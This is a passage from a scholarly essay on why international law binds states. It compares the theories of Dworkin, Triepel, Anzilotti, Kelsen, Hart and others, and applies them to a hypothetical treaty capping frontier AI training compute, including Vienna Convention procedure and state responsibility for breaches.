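The generous reading does not answer the objection either. If the needs of international life hold A to its promise, then those needs explain the duty, not A's will. Another of Jellinek's ideas is the "normative force of the factual", roughly the tendency of people to treat what regularly happens as what ought to happen. Van de Poppe finds that it conflicts with Hume's law, the principle that facts alone never establish what anyone ought to do. Years of compliance might make officials in A feel bound by the training cap, but their feeling would not prove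 that A has a duty. Triepel's attempt to replace the will of one state with the common will of the parties has a similar weakness, because A can stop sharing that will.

### Dworkin's attack on consent

One attractive explanation of how a sovereign state can be subject to law is that it consented. Dworkin thought that most international lawyers accept this explanation and treat Article 38(1), the International Court's list of sources, as a list of the ways states consent. He found this account incomplete because the list does not rank treaties against custom or set the number of states that must follow a practice before it binds the rest. Some of the rules on the list also bind states that never accepted them, which is hard to explain if consent is the basis of international law.

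His more basic objection is that basing law on consent is circular. Before states can accept a custom as law, their officials need a test of what the law is. That test cannot be whether they have consented, because whether they have consented is what they are trying to find out. Copying other states does not solve the problem, since those states need a test too.

Dworkin sees a problem with consent even in treaties, which look like an easier case. The people who bear the burden of an old treaty may have had no part in choosing the leaders who signed it, and their constitution may have changed completely since then. An analogy with contract law does not help, because contracts do not bind outsiders. A constitution that makes treaties part of national law does not help either, because "what domestic law creates it can destroy". In his view, the principle *pacta sunt servanda* only restates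 that treaties bind, without explaining why.

The remark about domestic law repeats the revocation objection. Michael Green, who reviewed the essay for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, thinks Dworkin's real target is every theory in which a national legal system limits itself, with consent just the most obvious example. Green adds that Dworkin's own earlier theory had the same weakness. In *Law's Empire* (1986), a community's law depends on the best moral justification of its legal practices, so a community with different practices could escape an international rule.

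### Legitimacy as a source of duties

Dworkin treats law as a branch of morality, but he does not think every moral duty is a legal one. A legal right is one that people can demand that a court enforce now, without waiting for a further political decision. No international court can enforce rights against every state, so Dworkin imagines one with jurisdiction over all nations and effective sanctions to support its judgments, where states can bring cases fairly easily. In his view, international law consists of the rights and duties that such a court could properly enforce. He admits the court is a fantasy, but he uses it to separate law from decency and good policy, since a court with such power would have no right to force states to be generous or wise.

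To work out what the court should enforce, Dworkin asks what gives a government the right to rule. In a 2011 lecture in Buenos Aires, also called *A New Philosophy for International Law*, he named three conditions. The state must have come into existence properly. It must govern democratically and respect basic human rights. The international system that secures its power must also be legitimate. A government rules its territory partly because the system of sovereign states recognises its borders and protects it from interference. If that system has serious moral defects, they weaken every government's claim to rule.

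Dworkin thinks the defects are serious. Borders are often accidents of geography and royal marriage. Sovereignty lets governments terrorise their own citizens and stops other nations from rescuing them. It also makes it nearly impossible to solve problems that need coordination, such as banking crises and climate change. He compares these to prisoner's dilemmas, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Each government therefore has a duty to reduce the defects, for the sake of its own right to govern. Besson (2020), in *Sovereign States and their International Institutional Order*, divides this duty of mitigation into two parts. A state must improve its own legitimacy by accepting shared limits, and it must improve the legitimacy of the international order.

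Many different reforms might do this, so Dworkin adds a principle of salience to narrow the choice. If a significant number of states, with a significant population, have developed an agreed code of practice by treaty or in some other way, other states have a prima facie duty to join them, meaning a real duty that stronger reasons can override. *A Reply to Dworkin's New Theory of International Law* (Chilton, 2013) quotes his proviso that the duty holds only if wider adoption would improve the legitimacy of both the joining state and the international order. Salience also explains why treaties and custom count as sources of law, since states have come to rely on them to make rules. In his lecture, Dworkin described the United Nations as "an engine of salience" and rejected the idea that it is only a large treaty between its members.

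This explains why a state cannot revoke such a duty. A's legislature can repeal a statute, and A's government can withdraw its signature, but neither can change what gives a government the right to rule. The duty may still end if states abandon the practice or if it turns out to do harm, since these involve more than a change in A's will. A state also doesn't have to accept the duty to be bound by it, because the duty never depended on its acceptance.

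### Is there a duty to improve legitimacy?

Dworkin's whole argument depends on each government having a duty to improve its own legitimacy. In a Jotwell review, Green objects that Dworkin asserts this duty without justifying it. A defender of Dworkin replied in a comment on the review that states, like individuals, have moral responsibilities, and that part of a state's responsibility is to help its citizens meet theirs, including those to humanity.

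The Brazilian legal philosopher Thomas Bustamante developed this defence in *Revisiting Dworkin's Philosophy of International Law* (2017). In the Portuguese version, *Reexaminando a filosofia do direito internacional de Ronald Dworkin* (2017), he sets out assumptions that the theory needs, including one that will put off many lawyers, that moral judgments can be objectively true. Another difficulty is that if citizens already have duties to humanity, those duties seem to explain most of what a state owes to foreigners, and the state's concern for its own legitimacy looks like an unnecessary step in the explanation.

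Besson answers this better by arguing that a state cannot secure equality for its own citizens without an international order in which states are equals. Concern for one's own people is therefore inherently connected to concern for the international order, and a critic is wrong to treat the theory as one of purely domestic justice.

### Voters, losers and future negotiations

Adam Chilton, then at the University of Chicago Law School, asked what elected officials should do under Dworkin's theory when their citizens oppose an international rule. If the officials may refuse to comply, Chilton argued, the theory differs little from one based on consent. If they must comply, they override the democratic participation that Dworkin counts as part of legitimacy.

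Svantesson, in *A Reply to a Reply*, answers that a prima facie duty lies between these extremes. Participation is one of several aims a state must balance, along with protection from aggression, protection from domestic barbarism, and coordination where it is essential. This makes the theory consistent, but it gives A's parliament little help. Svantesson concedes that Dworkin may not have fully worked out how to balance these aims.

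Chilton also points out that many coordination problems are not prisoner's dilemmas, because some states lose from cooperation. Russia and Canada, for example, might gain from a warmer climate. Svantesson thinks this repeats the first objection, and he doubts that any country would gain after accounting for refugees and other effects. He may be right about the climate, but the second objection is separate because what voters want can differ from what benefits them. It matters for AI because a training cap could hurt a state with a leading laboratory much more than a state with none.

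Chilton's third objection is to Dworkin's view that courts should interpret agreements so as to help reduce the defects of the state system. Chilton argues that if courts hold states to more than they thought they had promised, governments will resist even weak wording in the next negotiation. Svantesson replies that treaty language is usually vague and that states rarely have one exact meaning in mind. He adds that broad readings help campaigners who use treaties to press their own governments for change. But he accepts that international law must not become so strong that it scares states off, which concedes much of Chilton's point.

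### The imagined court and the missing role of consent

The legal philosopher John Tasioulas published a more damaging criticism in 2021. He argues that states make agreements knowing that no court with the powers Dworkin imagined exists, and that some would refuse to sign if one did. He is almost certain that the United States and the United Kingdom would have rejected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights if an international court could have enforced it. It is therefore odd to interpret what they accepted as if such a court could enforce it. Tasioulas also doubts that a rule that would work well under such a court creates a duty in a world without one, where the rule may be ineffective or harmful.

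Dworkin anticipated the objection that powerful states would never submit to the court. He replied that the court is only a device for identifying the law, and that philosophers should have a better theory ready when governments want one. This reply answers the charge of impracticality but does not address Tasioulas's example. A training cap that is safe when a court can punish cheating may be dangerous for A if B can cheat without being caught.

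Lefkowitz (2024), in *A new philosophy for international legal skepticism?*, uses Dworkin's own standard against him. On Lefkowitz's reading, Dworkin counts coercive government as law only if it follows the rule of law out of equal concern and respect for everyone subject to it. The present international system may fail that test, since states largely use it to pursue their own interests. If it does, international law is not really law in Dworkin's sense, and officials may sometimes tell noble lies about what it requires or decline to apply it. Dworkin's answer was that the system, reborn in 1945, is very young but already a genuine legal order. *Legal Interpretivism Beyond The State* contains a related criticism, that Dworkin was arguing for reform from first principles instead of interpreting existing law.

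Tasioulas also thinks that Dworkin chose too easy an opponent. The French lawyer Prosper Weil was already lamenting the decline of the consent theory in 1983, and many lawyers now accept that a broad consensus can bind states that are not part of it. But Tasioulas argues that consent is still necessary for treaties. A treaty binds much as a promise does, and a deeper principle, such as protecting those who rely on it, can explain why.

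Besson largely agrees with Dworkin that consent is not the ultimate ground of international law, but she thinks he underrates its role. In practice, treaty duties still arise through consent. The consent of a democratic state also gives its people some control over the rules that apply to them, so she treats it as a democratic qualification on legitimacy. Her emphasis on consent is the most useful correction to Dworkin. Legitimacy may give A a reason to cooperate with B on dangerous AI, but only their agreement can explain why the cap is 10^27 FLOP and not 10^26.

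### A government that wants to leave

Suppose the example agreement is a treaty and an election in A brings in a government that opposes it. A laboratory wants to start a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The four clauses do not mention withdrawal, and the international rules that would fill the gap are a separate matter.

On Austin's account, the new government would break no law by leaving the treaty, although B and other states may respond with hostility. Any licensing statute in A would still bind the laboratory until the legislature repealed it. Hegel would accept that A ought to keep the treaty, but would let the government put A's welfare first. For Zorn, repealing A's law on the cap would end the obligation for both A and the laboratory.

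Jellinek would be stricter about the order of events. The government could not approve the run while the cap was in force. It would first have to change the commitment in legal form and accept some new limit, perhaps a higher cap. B could then no longer insist on the original cap, unless the legal forms required B's consent.

Under Dworkin's theory, an election victory would not release A from the treaty. The practice of keeping treaties is salient and helps to make the international order legitimate, so A has a reason to keep this one even if its voters have changed their minds. The government would need a better argument, such as that B had secretly exceeded the cap or that improved algorithms had made the figure useless as a measure of danger. Dworkin's concern about old treaties also limits A's obligation. If the cap no longer protects anyone, he would think it unfair to burden A's present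 citizens only because earlier politicians signed the treaty. B might find this too flexible, since A's government would usually be the first to judge whether the cap still served its purpose, and there might be no actual court with the power to correct that judgment.

### A state that never joined

State C did not sign the agreement, and it invites laboratories from A and B to use its data centres. Under a theory that bases international law on each state's will, C has no duty to observe the cap, because C has not consented to it. A and B can press C to join, but they cannot accuse it of breaking a commitment.

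For Dworkin, C could be bound even though it refused to join. His principle of salience requires a significant number of states with a significant population. If A and B were the United States and China, they would have about a fifth of the world's people, but two states are hardly a significant number. The case that C is bound would be stronger if dozens of other states joined and the agreement clearly reduced a danger that no state could control alone.

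Even then, C's duty to follow the clauses would not be equally strong for each one. Reporting serious incidents within 24 hours requires little of C and helps every state protect its people. Clause 1 is harder to extend to C. If C needed the joint approval of A and B for large training runs, two foreign governments would control research in C, and C's citizens could not vote in either country. That conflicts with Dworkin's aim of giving people some part in decisions that govern them. C might have a duty to join a cap that gave it a say, but no duty to accept this one.

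In his lecture, Dworkin proposed a way to bind unwilling states to a climate agreement, and the same procedure could apply to AI. The United Nations General Assembly would resolve that a scheme binds every nation once it wins a majority of the Assembly's votes, of the world's population as represented by the Assembly's members, of the Security Council, and of the Council's five permanent members. If the United States and China were in favour, one more permanent member would make a majority of the five. Dworkin believed that the Assembly had the power to adopt such a procedure, but he conceded that few nations would accept his theory.

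## Accounts that treat international law as its own legal order

Jellinek could not explain why a state that limits itself may not later lift the limit, because he recognised nothing above the state's own will. From the end of the nineteenth century, other jurists took the separate-source view, looking for the source of international obligation outside any single state. They disagreed about whether that source is a joint will, a first rule or the practice of states, but they all faced the same logical difficulty.

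### The regress problem

State A's agreement to the training cap creates a legal duty only if some rule gives it that effect. Two ministers can agree over dinner to back each other's candidates for a United Nations post without owing each other anything in law. Explaining A's duty by its agreement therefore relies on a further rule, R, that agreements of the right kind bind the states that make them.

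The rule that agreements are binding (*pacta sunt servanda*) also needs a basis, and that basis cannot be consent. A state's agreement to the rule would bind it only if some rule already made agreements binding. If that is the same rule, the argument is circular. If it is a different rule, the same question arises about that one, without end. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention restates the rule but cannot provide its basis, because the convention is itself an agreement.

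James Brierly, an Oxford lawyer, made the classic English version of this argument in 1928, in a chapter reprinted in Clapham (2021), *James Brierly, The Law of Nations*. Brierly argued that a state obliged only by what it consents to is not obliged at all. Supporters of consent usually add that a state cannot withdraw its consent. He replied that they are then relying on another source of obligation without admitting it, because the state may no longer consent. On this argument, consent can create duties only within a legal system that already binds states.

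National law has the same problem. A's licensing statute binds a laboratory because A's constitution lets parliament legislate. That constitution may owe its authority to an earlier one, but no earlier law authorised the first. So a defender of the domestic-authority view cannot escape the regress by pointing to A's constitution. Modern theorists have had to end the regress differently from the Chaldeans, Egyptians and Chinese, who, Wehberg reports, relied on religion and made the gods of both parties guarantors of the contract.

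### A common will of several states

Triepel (1907), in *Völkerrecht und Landesrecht* ("International Law and National Law", first published in 1899), argued that only a common will, formed when the wills of several states merge, can create international law. He defined a legal rule as the declared content of a will that stands above individual wills. No single state's will stands above other states, so no state can make international law alone. Matching statutes cannot create it either. If states A and B each enacted a cap of 10^27 FLOP, there would be two national laws but no rule between the two countries.

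Triepel held that states form this common will through a *Vereinbarung*, a law-making agreement in which they all want the same rule for themselves. An ordinary contract does not create such a will because its parties want different things, as when a seller wants money and a buyer wants goods. Clause 1 would qualify as a *Vereinbarung* because A and B adopt the same limit, but a sale of chips from A to B would not. Karl Bergbohm had drawn a similar distinction in 1876 but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to *The Legal Basis of International as Inter-Systemic Relations*, Bergbohm was puzzled by texts such as the Geneva Convention of 1864 on wounded soldiers, which was intended as general law but bound only its signatories. He decided that such texts were formal declarations and that *pacta sunt servanda* did not apply to them.

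Triepel also had a good answer to Jellinek's claim that states regularly bind themselves in domestic law. He regarded "the state" as an abstraction from the many people who act for it. When a constitution is said to oblige the state, the legal order is imposing duties on officials towards other people, so nobody is commanding himself. The domestic example therefore does not show that one state could create law between itself and another by giving itself an order.

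When critics asked why a common will binds, Triepel replied that lawyers cannot answer the equivalent question about national law. They can trace a statute to a constitution and the constitution to something older, but the same question then arises about the older source. He concluded that the ground of law's validity is not itself legal. He suggested that states are bound because the common will is partly their own, but admitted that a state's will can change. If it does, he argued, a lawyer can be content with the fact that the state still feels bound.

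This is candid, but it leaves B with little to rely on if a new government in A announces that it feels no obligation, because Triepel offers no further argument. The French jurist Georges Scelle noticed this gap, objecting that Triepel never made clear whether a state may withdraw from a law-making agreement, or why such an agreement should bind more firmly than a contract. Hamamoto (2019) reproduces the passage in *国際社会における国内法と国内社会における国際法*, a set of readings for law students in Kyoto.

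Scelle ultimately based international law on social necessity. He thought that societies that trade need their agreements kept, so trade generates *pacta sunt servanda*. If a national law contradicts a rule that their relations depend on, he thought, either the law will fall into disuse or the relations will collapse. But such conflicts can last. The World Trade Organization ruled against an American trademark law in 2002, and the United States kept it for more than two decades while trade with Europe went on. Even where Scelle's prediction holds, it concerns what states will do and doesn't establish what A owes B.

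### A first rule

Anzilotti, then president of the Permanent Court of International Justice, argued in *Cours de droit international* (1929) that lawyers must assume *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept) without proof, because every other rule of international law depends on it. There may be moral or political arguments for keeping agreements, but he considered them irrelevant to legal science. He said the same of the national rule that people must obey parliament. A norm belongs to international law if, and only if, its force derives from *pacta sunt servanda*.

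This solves the problem of revocation because A's duty comes from R and not from A's will, so A cannot end it by changing its mind. Anzilotti thought Jellinek's theory could not achieve the same result, however ingeniously it was argued. He also argued, against Triepel, that observation alone cannot show that a collective will has the power to impose obligations.

On this account, all international law has to come from agreements, so Anzilotti treated custom as tacit agreement. Brierly's chapter contains a strong objection to this. If "tacit consent" means consent inferred from a state's conduct, it cannot explain why other states treat a newly independent country as bound by existing custom from the start, before it has done anything from which they could infer consent. If it means consent that is presumed although nobody gave it, it is a fiction that serves only to save the theory. Kunz,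 in *The Meaning and the Range of the Norm Pacta Sunt Servanda*, calls R a positive norm of general international law. If R is itself part of the law that states have made, the explanation cannot end with R.

Kelsen traced the validity of international law one step further back. In the extracts from his *General Theory of Law and State* that Hamamoto reprints, he starts from the decision of an international court. Suppose a court orders A to compensate B for a run above the cap. The decision is valid because a treaty set up the court. The treaty is valid because of *pacta sunt servanda*, a rule of general international law, which is created by custom. So the basic norm has to make custom a source of law. Kelsen words it as "The States ought to behave as they have customarily behaved."

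Kelsen held that lawyers presuppose this basic norm, rather than prove it, whenever they treat an international act as legally valid. Scelle objected that a scientific hypothesis needs to be verified, which is a little unfair because the basic norm is not a prediction and no observation could confirm an "ought". The real weakness is that Kelsen gives a doubter no reason to presuppose the norm. An official in A who regards treaties as mere policy, for example, has not made a logical mistake.

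### One legal system or two

Triepel concluded that national and international law are separate legal orders because they have different sources. Anzilotti agreed that they are separate, but his reason was that each has its own basic norm. He held that international law limits the power of states without having granted it, and that nothing is more repugnant to governments than the idea that they exercise powers lent to them by an international order.

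Kelsen thought national and international law formed a single legal system. A country's first constitution has no earlier national law behind it, but under international law's principle of effectiveness, a new constitution is valid if people generally obey the legal order built on it. The basic norm of each national system therefore depends on a rule of international law. Kelsen's claim is about what validates a constitution in legal reasoning now, so the fact that states existed long before this principle does not refute it.

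If A's parliament passes a statute permitting runs of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, Triepel and Anzilotti would say the statute is valid in A's legal system but A has broken its duty under international law. Kelsen would say the statute conflicts with a higher norm, as an unconstitutional statute does, but remains valid until someone with the power to annul it does so. Unless A's constitution gives its courts that power, both theories imply that the laboratory may go ahead and that A is in breach.

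Kelsen also believed that a lawyer can construct the single system of national and international law in two ways. She can start with international law and derive the authority of national systems from it, or she can start with the law of her own state and treat international law as valid because that state recognises it. The second approach oddly implies that the legal systems of all other countries also get their validity through hers, while a lawyer in another country would say the same about his own. Kelsen compared this approach to a philosophy that begins from one's own self. He thought that legal science could not rule it out and that the choice between the two was political, with nationalists likely to prefer the second and internationalists the first.

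He insisted that this choice does not change the content of international law. If A's lawyers put national law first, the law that A recognises still includes *pacta sunt servanda*, and A still owes B compliance with the cap. The two approaches would give different results if A stopped recognising international law altogether, but few governments would want to lose the protection it gives their borders and embassies.

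### Rules without a master rule

Hart argued in chapter X of *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the search for a basic norm was a mistake. He thought international law has no rule of recognition, a master rule that identifies the others, and does not need one. In his view, more developed legal systems have such a rule, but a group can have binding rules without it if its members use them as standards, criticise those who depart from them and press for conformity. He thought Kelsen's basic norm added nothing, because it amounts only to a requirement that states observe the rules they already accept.

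In the same chapter, Hart also attacked self-limitation, the theory that states are bound only by obligations they impose on themselves. He found no argument for it beyond a certain idea of sovereignty. But a sovereign state is one that is free of certain kinds of control, and nobody can know how free it is without first looking at the rules. Hart also argued that the theory is incoherent, because a promise creates a duty only if a rule already makes promises binding. His final objection was that the theory does not fit the facts. General international law applied to Iraq as soon as it became independent in 1932, and to Israel in 1948. A state that acquires a coast for the first time becomes subject to the rules about territorial waters whether or not it accepts them.

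Hart's stopping point resembles Triepel's feeling of being bound, but it rests on a shared practice rather than on the attitude of the state that owes the duty. The practice continues when one member changes its mind. If A's new government stops feeling bound by the training cap, B will still protest and cite the treaty, and third states will still treat A's conduct as a breach. A itself will probably argue that the treaty permits what it did, which governments don't argue about rules they consider meaningless.

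Hart does not give A a reason to care about the practice. Brierly tried to. In the formulation that Clapham quotes, reasonable people, alone or associated in a state, have to believe that "order and not chaos" governs the world they live in. This is too general to select particular rules, since an orderly world might allow any state to leave any treaty on a year's notice. But it fits well with Hart's account. The practice of states makes R a rule of law, and the need for a settled order explains why the practice is worth keeping. Together they seem to be the most defensible place to stop, since neither depends on a fictional will or an axiom that a doubter can reject. They do make R vulnerable, because it would cease to be law if most states came to regard treaties as optional.

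### *Wimbledon* and *Lotus*

In the 1920s the Permanent Court decided two cases that lawyers on both sides of the debate still quote. The first concerned the *Wimbledon*, a British steamer carrying munitions to Poland in March 1921, as Poland's war with Soviet Russia was ending. Germany's neutrality orders forbade such cargoes, so it refused to let the ship through the Kiel Canal. But the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. In 1923 the Court ruled against Germany and awarded damages.

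The Court held that one state's neutrality order could not prevail over the treaty, as one would expect on the separate-source view. Germany had also argued that such a broad duty would take away its sovereignty. The Court answered that the right to enter into international engagements is "an attribute of State sovereignty", a phrase that defenders of the domestic-authority view rely on. The phrase supports their account of how Germany came to be bound, but it does not help them explain why Germany could not use the same sovereign right again to reopen the question. Anzilotti was one of three judges who dissented. He and Max Huber accepted that treaties bind, but thought that, in case of doubt, a treaty should not be read as taking away a state's right to protect its neutrality.

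In *Lotus* (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice upheld Turkey's prosecution of a French officer by the president's casting vote, after the judges split six to six. The Court said that the rules binding states come from the states' own free will. It also said that international law's first restriction on a state is that it may not exercise its power in another state's territory without a rule that permits it, and it did not ask whether Turkey or France had ever accepted that restriction. The Court traced Turkey's right to prosecute to Turkish sovereignty, but only within the limits that international law sets. Both those who treat international law as a separate source and those who ground it in national authority can therefore cite parts of the judgment.

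Without a treaty, the judgment has fairly clear consequences for AI. A may allow training runs of any size at home unless some rule forbids it, and B may not send inspectors into A's data centres without permission. States can change these defaults by agreement. A 1958 convention changed the result in *Lotus* by reserving prosecutions after collisions on the high seas for the ship's flag state and the accused person's own state.

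### What consent still explains

If R comes first, consent is no longer the foundation of international law, but treaties still require it. In 1956, while drafting treaty rules for the United Nations' International Law Commission, Gerald Fitzmaurice based treaty obligation on consent together with a principle of law that consent creates obligations.

Contracts work the same way. A person who signs one uses a power that the law of contract gives her. She decides whether to be bound and to what, but she did not create that law, and her power to make a contract does not include a power to cancel it alone. Similarly, A's consent explains why A, and not State C, owes B a cap of 10^27 FLOP, while R explains why A cannot withdraw that consent whenever it likes. This is the best modern defence of consent, and Brierly had already allowed for it when he accepted that treaties create obligations within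 a system that binds. It appeals politically because no majority of states can impose a treaty cap on A. But a supporter of the domestic-authority view who adopts this defence concedes that R does not come from A.

The defence works less well for custom. Many lawyers accept that a state is exempt from a custom if it objects persistently while the custom is forming. But silence often counts as acceptance, an objection made after the custom has formed is too late, and a state that did not yet exist had no chance to object.

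The view that international law rests on state consent fails for peremptory norms, such as the prohibitions of genocide and slavery, which no state may contract out of. If two states agreed to share AI models in order to plan a genocide, their treaty would be void even if both had freely consented. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a norm is peremptory if "the international community of States as a whole" accepts it as one, which does not require every state to agree. France was the only country to vote against the convention in 1969, and this article was its main reason.

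In *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983), Prosper Weil argued that international law lets states with very different values live together because it does not rank those values and does not bind states without their consent. In his view, lawyers were weakening it by ranking some norms above others, giving some legal force to non-binding resolutions, and extending treaty rules to states that had never joined. He feared that a group of influential states would speak for the "international community" and impose its preferences on the rest.

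Weil shows that binding states without their consent may be dangerous, but not that international law never does so, and his argument therefore does not refute Brierly or Hart. His fear is still realistic for AI, where a few countries have most of the advanced chips and laboratories. If A and B were those countries, they might describe their own cap as a duty owed by everyone, and C would have good reason to question whether it had agreed.

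### What the theories change for the example agreement

Suppose that A, after signing the example agreement, makes a second treaty with C and promises to host a joint training run above the cap. In *The Dialectic of Duplicity*, Binder (1985) finds two opposed answers to such conflicts. On the older view, the second treaty is void. On the newer view, it is valid, although A may be in breach of the first. Binder connects the older view with the belief that treaty rights come from an international order above the parties, and the newer one with the belief that they depend on the will of the signatories. The theory therefore matters to C, which would have no treaty on the older view but a valid claim against A on the newer one. It also matters to B, because A could not plead a competing duty under a void treaty. Binder's example was Egypt's 1979 peace treaty with Israel, which conflicted with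 Egypt's earlier commitments to its Arab allies.

The theories also differ over how to classify a joint agency with the power to approve or stop training runs. Anzilotti thought that even a very close association, such as the League of Nations, remains part of international law as long as it rests on an agreement between independent states. In his view, if the members founded a world federal state, international law would end and the new state's public law would replace it. Kelsen would see the same change as a single legal system becoming more centralised.

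The theories agree about a laboratory in A that exceeds the cap while the treaty is in force. Triepel, Anzilotti, Kelsen, Hart and Brierly would all reject a new statute in A as an excuse. Fitzmaurice called the dispute between monists and dualists beside the point. In his 1957 lectures at The Hague, which Hamamoto also excerpts, he argued that international law is supreme in relations between states but has no general supremacy inside them. In his view, a state that exceeds its international limits commits a breach, but international law does not operate at the domestic level to stop it.

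B could not normally enforce clause 1 directly against the laboratory under any of these theories. Even Kelsen, who saw international and national law as a single system, thought that treaties usually let national law determine which people must act.

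## How a treaty on frontier AI would bind states

Whatever makes agreements binding, governments must take formal steps before a text on AI becomes a treaty in force. The United Nations convention on treaties sets out those steps. States can agree to change many of them, and the convention's default rules apply where they have not.

### Negotiation and signature

Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, all the states that draft a treaty must agree on its wording, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it. Adoption only fixes the text that each government may later accept or refuse, so it doesn't bind any state, including those that voted for it. The negotiators then authenticate the text, usually by signing or initialling it, so that no state can later claim that they agreed on a different version.

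Definitions determine much of what an AI treaty will require. Under Article 31, words have their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose, unless the parties intended a special one. "Training run" has no settled ordinary meaning, and clause 1 of the example agreement does not define it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines it as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning a finished model. It also counts every operation in full, even in less precise number formats, which chips can process faster. Without that rule, a laboratory could argue that each low-precision operation should count as only half.

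Under Article 12 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signature binds a state if the treaty gives it that effect or the negotiating states otherwise agreed that it would. Many treaties instead require ratification, a later act by which the state confirms its consent to the other parties, for example by handing over a formal document. A parliament may have to vote before the state can ratify, but that vote alone creates no duty to other states.

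A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it is already obliged under Article 18 not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. If State A signed the example agreement and then paid for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP to finish it before the cap applied, State B would have a plausible complaint. B's case would be weaker if a private laboratory rushed the run and A merely failed to stop it. A could also reply that a single run does not defeat the purpose of a cap meant to last for years, which is a fair answer unless the purpose was to prevent the first model of that size.

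### Consent and entry into force

A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes the effect of certain treaty provisions for itself. In a treaty with many parties, reservations let hesitant states join. A party that accepts a reservation may rely on the same exclusion or change in its dealings with the reserving state. If state A exempts its military data centres from declaration, for example, that party may withhold information about its own military data centres from A. In a treaty between only two states, a reservation amounts to a new offer, which the other state can refuse.

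A state that has consented to a treaty does not have to carry it out until the treaty enters into force. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the treaty set the conditions for this. If it sets none, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented. That default suits a treaty between two states, but in a negotiation among sixty governments it would let one of them delay the treaty indefinitely. Requiring ratification by particular states has a similar drawback. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 listed countries, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

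Article 25 offers a partial remedy by allowing states to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally. A and B could begin declaring data centres and reporting incidents on the day they sign, and delay the training cap until both have ratified. This would be useful for AI because a model generation can pass while a parliament debates a treaty. But unless the states have agreed otherwise, either can end provisional application just by notifying the other that it does not intend to become a party.

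Treaties do not normally apply retroactively either. Under Article 28, the cap would not apply to a model that A's laboratories had finished before the treaty entered into force, though it could apply to a training run still in progress on that date. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded their draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The draft leaves those models in use but limits any further training of them to 10^23 FLOP.

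### Performance and domestic excuses

Once the treaty is in force, Article 26 requires the parties to perform it in good faith, which matters when a rule is based on a number. If A's officials advised a laboratory to divide one project into three runs of 9 × 10^26 FLOP, each run would stay within the limit in clause 1, but A would be helping the laboratory evade the cap. The parties could still dispute the exact boundary. Under Article 31, later practice that shows their agreement can help settle it, so A and B would benefit from recording how they treat the first few borderline projects.

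Article 27's bar on using internal law as an excuse covers a state's constitution as well as its statutes. This could matter for the ban on some AI research that Scher and colleagues propose, which would require parties to stop people from publishing certain methods for training more capable models. A researcher could challenge a US law implementing the ban on free speech grounds. Scher and colleagues point to a close precedent from 1979, when the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether secrecy rules of this kind are constitutional. If a court struck down the law implementing the AI ban, the researcher could publish, and the United States would be in breach of the treaty.

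Negotiators can avoid this outcome by writing the limit into the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each party to adopt implementing measures "in accordance with its constitutional processes". A stronger clause could exempt a party from anything its constitution forbids, but the other parties would then be unsure what that party had agreed to do.

The exception that Article 27 mentions is in Article 46. It lets a state claim that its consent to a treaty was invalid, but only if giving that consent broke a fundamentally important national rule on who can conclude treaties and the breach was "manifest". A breach is manifest if it would be obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith. The free-speech problem does not qualify because it concerns what the treaty requires, not who approved it.

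States rarely succeed with this argument. In 1975 the heads of state of Cameroon and Nigeria signed a declaration on their maritime boundary. Nigeria later argued that its constitution had required approval from its Supreme Military Council, which had not given it. In 2002 the International Court of Justice accepted that rules about who may sign treaties are fundamental, but ruled against Nigeria. It held that a limit on a head of state's power is not manifest unless the state has at least publicised it properly, and that states have no general duty to follow constitutional developments in other countries. B would have a weaker case for relying on the signature of A's president if A had announced during the talks that only its parliament could approve a training cap.

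### Responsibility for a breach

A treaty need not list the consequences of a breach, because the general law of state responsibility supplies them. The usual statement of that law is a set of articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat much of their content as customary international law, although the articles are not a treaty. Under them, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The injured state does not always have to prove damage. If A broke clause 1 and the resulting model harmed nobody, B would still have a claim.

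The conduct of officials, ministries and courts counts as the state's own. A private company's conduct generally does not, unless the company exercises governmental authority, acts under the state's direction or control, or does something that the state later adopts as its own. The International Court of Justice applied this distinction after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. It did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, but found that Iran had broken its own duty to protect the embassy. Once Iran's leaders had approved the occupation and decided to continue it, the Court treated the militants' conduct as Iran's.

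If a private laboratory in A exceeds the cap, A is responsible for its own failure, not for the laboratory's decision. Whether A has failed depends on the wording of the clause. In clause 1, A promises a result, so it breaks the clause even if its inspectors worked diligently and the laboratory deceived them. If A had promised only to take reasonable measures against runs over the cap, B would have to show that those measures were inadequate. Clause 4 is less clear because it does not specify whether the 24 hours start when an incident happens or when A's government hears of it.

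A state in breach must stop the wrongful conduct if it is continuing and make full reparation. If the training run is still under way, A would have to halt it. If the run has finished, A could come closest to restoring the earlier situation by deleting the trained model, but this would not work if the laboratory has published the model's parameters and people elsewhere have copied them. Compensation covers financial loss, and if B has suffered none, A may owe little more than an acknowledgement or an apology. Reparation is therefore poor protection against the harm a training cap is meant to prevent.

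B may also take countermeasures, acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to an earlier breach. For example, it might stop declaring its data centres to A until A halts the run. B would normally have to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, and its response must be proportionate and not involve force. The International Law Commission also requires states to choose, as far as possible, measures that allow them to resume performance later. A run above the cap in B would be hard to justify under that requirement, because B could not usefully undo the training once others had copied the model. If B wrongly believed that A had broken the treaty, B's countermeasure would itself be a breach. Inspection clauses reduce this risk by giving B better evidence before it acts.

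### What a treaty adds to a statute

A could put most of the example agreement into a statute without involving B. The statute could cap training runs, register data centres and invite B's inspectors to visit. It would control A's own laboratories better than a treaty alone, since it could include licences, procedures and penalties.

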